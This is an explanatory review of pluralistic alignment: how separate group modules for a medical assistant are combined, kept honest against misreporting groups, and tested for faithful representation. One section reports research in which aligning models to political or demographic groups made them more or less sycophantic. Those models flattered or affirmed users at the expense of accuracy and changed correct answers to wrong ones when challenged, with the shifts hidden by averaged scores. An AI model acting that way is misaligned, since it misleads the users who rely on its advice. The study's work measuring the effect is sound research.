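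| Choices | Welfare lost compared with the utilitarian optimum |
|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better (Community Alignment) | 26.0% |
| Which recipient should get donated food | 31.0% |
| Which group a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% |

The loss was largest where majorities were narrowest. People mostly agreed on which features of a kidney patient should count in that patient's favour but disagreed about how much, while Moral Machine participants often wanted opposite things. These figures give a realistic estimate of the loss from ensuring honest reports, well below the theoretical worst case, though they depend on how well a weighted sum of features describes what people want.

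Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a separate vote on each question is strategyproof if every question has only two possible answers. Under their assumptions, even pooled training is strategyproof when annotators choose without noise. This is consistent with the Borda example because their system chooses between two answers with some randomness and is trained and used on the same kinds of pairs, whereas the Borda example returns the top answer out of four.

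Developers can build a single model that reproduces the lottery's average result for everyone. This saves computation, but that model is no longer modular.

### Paying for influence

Economists often make honesty worthwhile by charging people for the effect they have on others. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company then maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for straying from the base policy.

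Without payments, a group can benefit from misreporting its preferences under most conditions. If its scores are all above zero and not all equal, it can always gain by understating the score of its least favourite answer, whatever the others report. Sun and colleagues therefore use a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, in which each group pays the difference between the value the others could have received without it and the value they receive with it.

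Without the penalty, honest reports in the worked example select P. Patients are charged 1.95 weighted points, the difference between the 3.50 the other groups would get from S if patients were absent and the 1.55 they get from P. Carers are charged 0.30 and clinicians nothing. If clinicians lie to get Q, they gain 2.10 points (35% of the six-point difference) but are charged 2.60, so lying leaves them worse off.

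Sun and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 (7B), using two reward models in place of groups, one for harmlessness and one for humour. A second test used the quality and faithfulness of summaries. In the tests, a group lied by overstating its size or by exaggerating how much its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but after accounting for its payment, honesty was the best choice in every case. To save computation, they chose only among models made by merging parameters.

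Calculating the payments exactly requires an extra training run for each group, to measure what the others would have had without that group. Stopping those runs early keeps honesty optimal but can produce negative payments. Using saved versions of the main model avoids the extra training, but honesty is no longer guaranteed. The method also doesn't cover the Nash and maxmin rules, because their objectives aren't sums.

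A greater problem is that the points have to stand for money. Rich groups can more easily afford to report high values. A hospital can pay for a model that suits its staff, but a carers' group probably can't. This may be acceptable when businesses share a training service, but for a public medical assistant it would amount to selling influence over medical advice.

Park and colleagues also use mechanism design to get honest reports from annotators, who state probabilities instead of picking answers. Another approach, peer prediction, pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) suggests it for subjective feedback that nobody can check. It works best on annotators who mainly want the payment, but an activist who wants to change the model may be happy to give up the money.

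When reports can later be checked against the facts, developers can reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, do this for traffic reports that road sensors later confirm or contradict. They prove that their method makes honest reporting worthwhile. In the medical example, developers could use it for forecasts of relapse, but no measurement can show whether carers are right to prefer R.

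### Limits on influence

Developers can also limit the damage done by groups that lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a method that caps how much accommodating one participant may lower the average welfare of the others, compared with a reference policy. When a participant reaches the cap, the method reduces their weight relative to the others'.

A second constraint gives each person a minimum level of welfare. On Community Alignment, it protected the people whom other methods harmed, but a few people with unusual preferences accounted for most of what everyone else lost. The method calculates welfare from reported preferences, so people can gain extra weight by exaggerating harm. The first constraint is safer if developers expect people to lie, but the second protects minorities better if reports are honest.

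### Captured modules and false groups

A module can misrepresent its group even if everyone who contributes is honest. If 50 carers make 67 comparisons each and five activists make 700 each, the activists supply 51% of the data. Giving each person equal weight, as Bose and colleagues do for their shared reward functions, reduces the activists' share to 9%. Equal weighting doesn't help if few other carers take part, so developers should recruit members at random instead of relying on volunteers. Taking the median of members' preferences would also limit the activists' effect, although the guarantee from Kleine Buening and colleagues would then require far more comparisons from each person.

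An organisation can also invent members. If a clinicians' association overstates its numbers by 25%, the utilitarian rule picks Q instead of P, and if it triples them, the rule picks S. The VCG payment makes this lie unprofitable for a group that registers once. But if the association registers two groups, each at three times the clinicians' true number, it gets S and pays nothing. S would still win if either group were removed, so neither appears to have affected the result.

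Registering false groups defeats both the payments and equal weighting of modules. A group can exploit equal weighting even by splitting openly into several groups. Developers therefore have to verify who the members are and set the weights from outside sources. Membership is easy to verify for clinicians, who are on professional registers. It is much harder to verify for carers, many of whom belong to no organisation, so strict checks could exclude the people who most need a module.

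### Modules with intolerable aims

Some modules may represent their members accurately and still be dangerous. Suppose 1% of the population belongs to a movement that wants the assistant to tell everyone to stop all their medicines. Under the utilitarian rule, its module would rarely affect the answer. Under the maxmin rule, it could veto every other answer. A lottery that draws a group at random would prevent lying, but one user in a hundred would still get the movement's advice.

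This is the strongest reason to screen modules. Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up everyone's utilities, also wanted to exclude preferences based on malice or envy. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that developers should put a non-negotiable minimum standard first and admit that it rules out many preferences people actually hold.

The objection is that whoever does the screening can control the result. If the operator of the medical assistant declares the carers' module unacceptable and keeps the other two modules' weights in proportion, Q's average rises to 6.44, above P's 6.06. An operator who wanted more cautious advice could get it this way without changing the rule or anyone's scores. Bachmann and colleagues want the public to decide how much each group counts, and the case for this seems even clearer when the decision is whether a group counts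 at all. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and limits give power to whoever sets them, but point out that pooled training already gives developers this power, through their choice of annotators, without anyone seeing it.

Screening answers is usually better than screening groups. A published rule against telling people to stop essential medicines without medical advice would block the movement's answer no matter who proposed it, but the movement's members would still have a say on other questions. The operator would still have some power, because removing one answer can change which of the others wins. An outside body should therefore approve the rule and hear appeals, and the operator should publish how often the rule changed the result.

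## Testing whether each group is still represented

A system can fail one of its groups even when the reports are honest, the groups are sensible and the rule is published. The group's module may misjudge what members want, the combining step may ignore the module, or the final answers may serve the group badly even though both earlier steps work. Developers should test for these failures in that order, because each has a different remedy. If carers complain about the assistant, developers can use the first two tests to find out whether to rebuild the carers' module or repair the combining step. If both tests pass, other groups' preferences have outweighed the carers' under the rule, and only a different rule or different weights would help the carers.

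### Is each module faithful to its group?

The simplest test is to ask members of the group new questions and count how often the module picks the same answer. Members disagree with each other, so the result should be compared with the highest agreement possible. If patients split 80–20 on every question, a module that gives one answer per question can't match more than 80% of their answers.

Where a survey shows how a group divides, developers can also measure the distance between the predicted and surveyed shares for each answer. A common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. The earlier patients' module, which always predicts P although only 60% of patients prefer it, has a distance of 0.40. A model can have a small distance and still omit an answer that some of the group chose. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large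 Language Models* gives the example of a group that divides 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, a distance of only 0.10.

Developers have to run these tests on each group separately. In another example from the same paper, two equal groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and the model swaps the two rates. It predicts the combined population's rate exactly, but its distance from each group is 0.60.

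A module should also represent its group better than the same model does without it. The paper suggests measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers before and after adding the group's instructions or training. If the carers' module reduces that distance from 0.50 to 0.35, the model's answers have moved 0.15 closer to the carers' answers. A module that reproduces a stereotype can change the model's answers a lot and still leave them further from the group's. The test should include some questions on which the groups agree, because a module that creates differences where there are none also misrepresents its group.

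The surveyed shares are estimates too. If 40% of a sample of 50 carers choose an answer, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a five-point difference between two modules means very little. With 500 carers the margin is about four points.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A module can agree with its group on familiar cases for the wrong reasons, and then make mistakes when the cases change. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested whether language models weigh information as an organisation does. They fitted one regression to the organisation's past decisions and another to a language model's decisions on the same cases. Each regression gives every feature of a case a weight. They then compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they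 are opposed.

The first organisation was the European Court of Human Rights. Ten models judged 1,000 cases about the right to a fair trial, which the researchers had reduced to 45 yes-or-no features. The similarity between a model's reasoning and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Models that reasoned more like the court were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.85), so accuracy would have been a fairly good guide to reasoning in this domain. Telling the models which features the court weighed most raised GPT-5.4-nano's similarity by 0.91 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 0.68.

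Accuracy was a poor guide in the second domain, old consumer credit decisions from Germany. Five models had accuracies between 44% and 54% on a test set that was half good risks and half bad. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants and was right 52.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% and was right 48.3% of the time. Applicants would notice that difference in approval rates, but it barely shows in the accuracy figures. None of the models reasoned much like the bank, with similarities from −0.25 to 0.06. The result shows that models with similar accuracy can have very different policies. It doesn't show that models can do a job well by very different reasoning, because their accuracy was close to guessing.

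The credit study also suggests that a more faithful module isn't always a better one. The bank's past decisions gave weight to applicants' sex and to whether they were foreign workers. When Weller and Barkett described the bank's policy to the models, the models relied more on legitimate features such as the applicant's checking account, but not more on sex or foreign-worker status. Most people would not call this a failure, though a bank that wanted an exact copy of its old policy would. Developers also can't check a module by asking it for its reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases but gave it little weight in its decisions.

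For the medical assistant, the same method could compare how much the dose, the patient's age and other medicines influence clinicians and their module. It captures only weighted sums of the features that someone thought to record.

### What else changes when a model learns a group's opinions

A module that writes text can also change in unintended ways. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They adapted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to each of 13 US groups, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods: a one-line description of the group in the prompt, fine-tuning on the group's preferred answers, and direct preference optimization on pairs of answers. This produced 156 adapted models.

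The researchers first measured how often a model's preferred answer to a new survey question matched the group's most common answer. Direct preference optimization raised this rate the most, and the table shows its results for six of the groups, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Match before | Match after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
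| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |
| All 13 groups | 39.8% | 47.1% | 7.3 |

Every group gained from training, but some gained more than others, even though groups within each category had the same amount of training data. The gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled. The gains were specific to each group. On questions where two groups' most common answers differed, the trained models picked their own group's answer 40.6% of the time and the other group's 28.0%. Before training, both figures were 29.1%. The one-line description raised the average match by only about one point, but Zhao and colleagues treat it as a minimum, and the result is weak evidence of what a full written brief could do.

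They then ran seven sycophancy tests that didn't mention any group. In some, people described a conflict in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' answers became more affirming towards these people, and models trained on Republicans' answers became less affirming by about the same amount, so an average over the two would show almost no change.

Changes within a single model cancelled out too. Zhao and colleagues put the seven shifts on a common scale and averaged them with and without their signs. Between half and seven tenths of the movement cancelled out in the signed average. By that average, 9 of the 52 models trained with direct preference optimization looked unchanged, although each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one measure. Changes also cancelled out within a single measure. When a user asked "are you sure?",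 three of the four models became more accurate overall but changed 7–16% of their answers from right to wrong.

Some of these shifts may not be flattery. A model that has learned a group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it has become no more flattering. The researchers also trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. Even so, developers should test every module on questions unrelated to its group and report each measure separately. A carers' module that has started to reassure users who are wrong about their dose is dangerous, even if it has become blunter on other measures and its average score hasn't changed.

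### Does removing a module change anything?

A module that represents its group faithfully doesn't help the group if it has no effect on the system's output. A direct check is to remove one module at a time, rescale the other weights and compare the results. The table shows the results for the worked example under the utilitarian rule, which picks P when all three modules are present. The last column gives the share of probability that moves to different answers when a module is removed from the policy formed by multiplying the modules' probabilities, with β = 0.5.

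| Module removed | New winner | That group's score, with and without its module | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | S | 10, 0 | 38% |
| Clinicians | P | 1, 1 | 36% |
| Carers | Q | 6, 2 | 16% |

The clinicians' module has 35% of the weight but does not change the winner on this question. The last column shows that the system still responds to it, and that it has more than twice the influence of the carers' module. Developers should therefore check scores or probabilities as well as winners, and use many questions. A module that changes nothing across several hundred varied questions has no influence, whatever its stated weight.

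The third column checks the direction of the change. Over many questions, a group should do better with its module than without it. If the group does worse, the system may be misreading the module's output.

The check matters most when a large model writes the final reply, as in *Modular Pluralism*, where only about half of the modules' comments made it into the reply. Replies can differ between runs even when nothing has changed, so developers need to run the complete system twice and subtract the difference between those runs from the effect they measure. They should also try replacing a comment with an irrelevant one of the same length, since shortening the prompt can itself change the reply.

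### Does the final behaviour serve each group?

Only members of a group can say with much authority whether it is still represented. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, offer a good model for testing this, although they didn't test a modular system. They asked 7,434 people in the United States for their positions on disputed issues such as abortion and gun control. Each person then rated four AI answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the two average approval ratings for GPT-5.4 over 20 issues and a fairness index calculated from them.

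| GPT-5.4's instructions | Conservative side | Liberal side | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal (its default answer) | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Give a paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The approval figures make it obvious which answers are one-sided. The index, which Srewa and colleagues use in their work on aggregation, hardly shows it. Its formula is

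fairness index = 1 / (1 + variance/mean²)

where the mean and variance are those of the groups' scores and each group counts equally. It reaches 1 when all the scores are the same. In the worked example it gives some strange advice.

| Answer | Scores (patients, clinicians, carers) | Average | Lowest | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 1, 6 | 5.67 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Q | 6, 7, 2 | 5.00 | 2 | 0.84 |
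| R | 4, 4, 10 | 6.00 | 4 | 0.82 |
| A useless answer | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

The index ranks the useless answer first. It also puts Q above R, although R has a higher average and a higher minimum score. If carers' score for R fell from 10 to 4, nobody would gain, but the index would rise from 0.82 to 1.00.

The index has two less obvious faults. With many groups, it barely falls when one gets nothing. If 99 groups score the same and the hundredth scores zero, the index is 0.99, which is the level at which APPA's training stops giving extra weight to badly served groups. The index also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 10 to every group's score for P raises the index from 0.70 to 0.95 without changing anyone's preferences.

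These faults appear in real results. In one comparison by Srewa and colleagues, models had to rank survey answers as people in different countries would. Training on the lowest score produced an index of about 0.99, but the model got the worst-served country's exact ranking right only about 28% of the time. Their adaptive method had a lower index, 0.97, but did slightly better for the worst-served country, at 31%. The index can also miss improvements. In Srewa and colleagues' APPA experiments, ordinary fine-tuning raised two models' average scores by 0.10 to 0.12 while the index stayed at about 0.94.

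Developers should report every group's score, the average and the lowest score, followed by any index of how much the scores differ. Such an index can improve because the best-served groups' scores fell, and the average can rise while one group's score falls. Reporting the scores with the index makes both cases visible. Developers should also report how many people each score is based on and its margin of error, because the lowest of many noisy scores will look bad partly by chance.

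Results for individual topics matter too. Stray and colleagues found that when an answer presented both sides instead of only a person's own, approval fell by less than 10% on average, but by 26% among conservatives on abortion.

### What the evidence rests on

Much of the evidence on combining groups' preferences comes from survey questions with fixed options, which let researchers compare a model's probabilities directly with the public's answers. But patients read written replies, and a model that predicts the right percentages may still write replies they dislike. The percentages also depend on the method used to obtain them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that the probability of a model's first token, the frequency of its sampled answers and the percentages it states when asked are different measurements.

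Tests of longer answers often use a model as the judge. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks for the range of views in a reply. OvertonBench relies on human judgments and PluralEval on a model's. Human judges can disagree with each other. In the sycophancy study, three people who scored the same 30 replies agreed fairly well on how affirming they were (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether they accepted the user's version of events (0.51).

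Using models in place of the groups themselves is riskier. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models' answers on behalf of many kinds of people varied much less than real people's opinions. Answers for broad groups were also inconsistent with answers for the narrower groups inside them. If simulated carers all give similar answers, a module that ignores disagreement among real carers will score well with them. The country results from Srewa and colleagues have a related weakness, since their targets also came from a model.

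The models in the APPA and sycophancy experiments were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems. A small model may need special training to represent a group that a stronger one could represent from a page of instructions. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because anyone considering a modular system today could instead describe the groups to a strong model.

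### A fair test against one strong model

Comparisons of modular systems with a single current model given the same group descriptions are hard to find. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong and colleagues) compares its role-based system with a model given no special instructions, a system that picks one community model, and *Modular Pluralism*. It lists no comparison with one model given all the role descriptions in its prompt.

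*VITAL* comes closest, and its results favour the single model. A general instruction to reflect diverse views did better than the modular system on the eight aligned models described earlier, and on six of the eight versions without alignment training. Human annotators who compared answers to 100 questions also tended to prefer the instructed model. The modular system did relatively better at matching how a population's answers divide, and was sometimes the best method for that task. However, the instruction didn't describe any particular groups, the community models contained little knowledge about health, and all the large models are now old.

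A convincing trial would compare two systems with the same underlying model, group briefs, weights and aggregation rule. One would run a separate module for each group and combine the results outside the model. The other would receive everything in a single prompt. If the modules had also learned from the groups' comparisons, the single-prompt system should receive those comparisons as examples. Otherwise, the modular system might perform better only because it had more data. Both systems should use similar amounts of computation and write replies of similar length, since length affected the *VITAL* results.

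New members of each group, who did not help write the briefs or give feedback, would then rate the replies without knowing which system produced them. The main measure should match the rule that the groups agreed on, such as the lowest group's approval for the maxmin rule or the weighted average for the utilitarian rule. The researchers should choose the measure and the smallest gain that would matter in advance. If ratings from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 560 ratings per group for each system, or roughly 3,400 in total for three groups and two systems. Stray and colleagues collected almost 30,000 approval ratings, so a study of this size is feasible.

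The single model would be hard to beat on questions where an answer can include several views. In the political study, when GPT-5.4 was told to present both sides, each side approved of its answers nearly as much as when it argued only for that side. The trial should therefore focus on questions where the assistant has to choose, such as whether to tell this patient how to stop the medicine tonight.

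The test should also include a point halfway through when clinicians revise their advice on one medicine. The researchers would edit only the clinicians' module in one system and only the clinicians' part of the prompt in the other. They would then check whether each system followed the new advice and whether its answers about other medicines stayed the same. In theory, modules have their clearest advantage in this kind of edit. If the two systems tied on approval but only the single model's other answers shifted after the edit, a hospital would still have good reason to choose the modular one.
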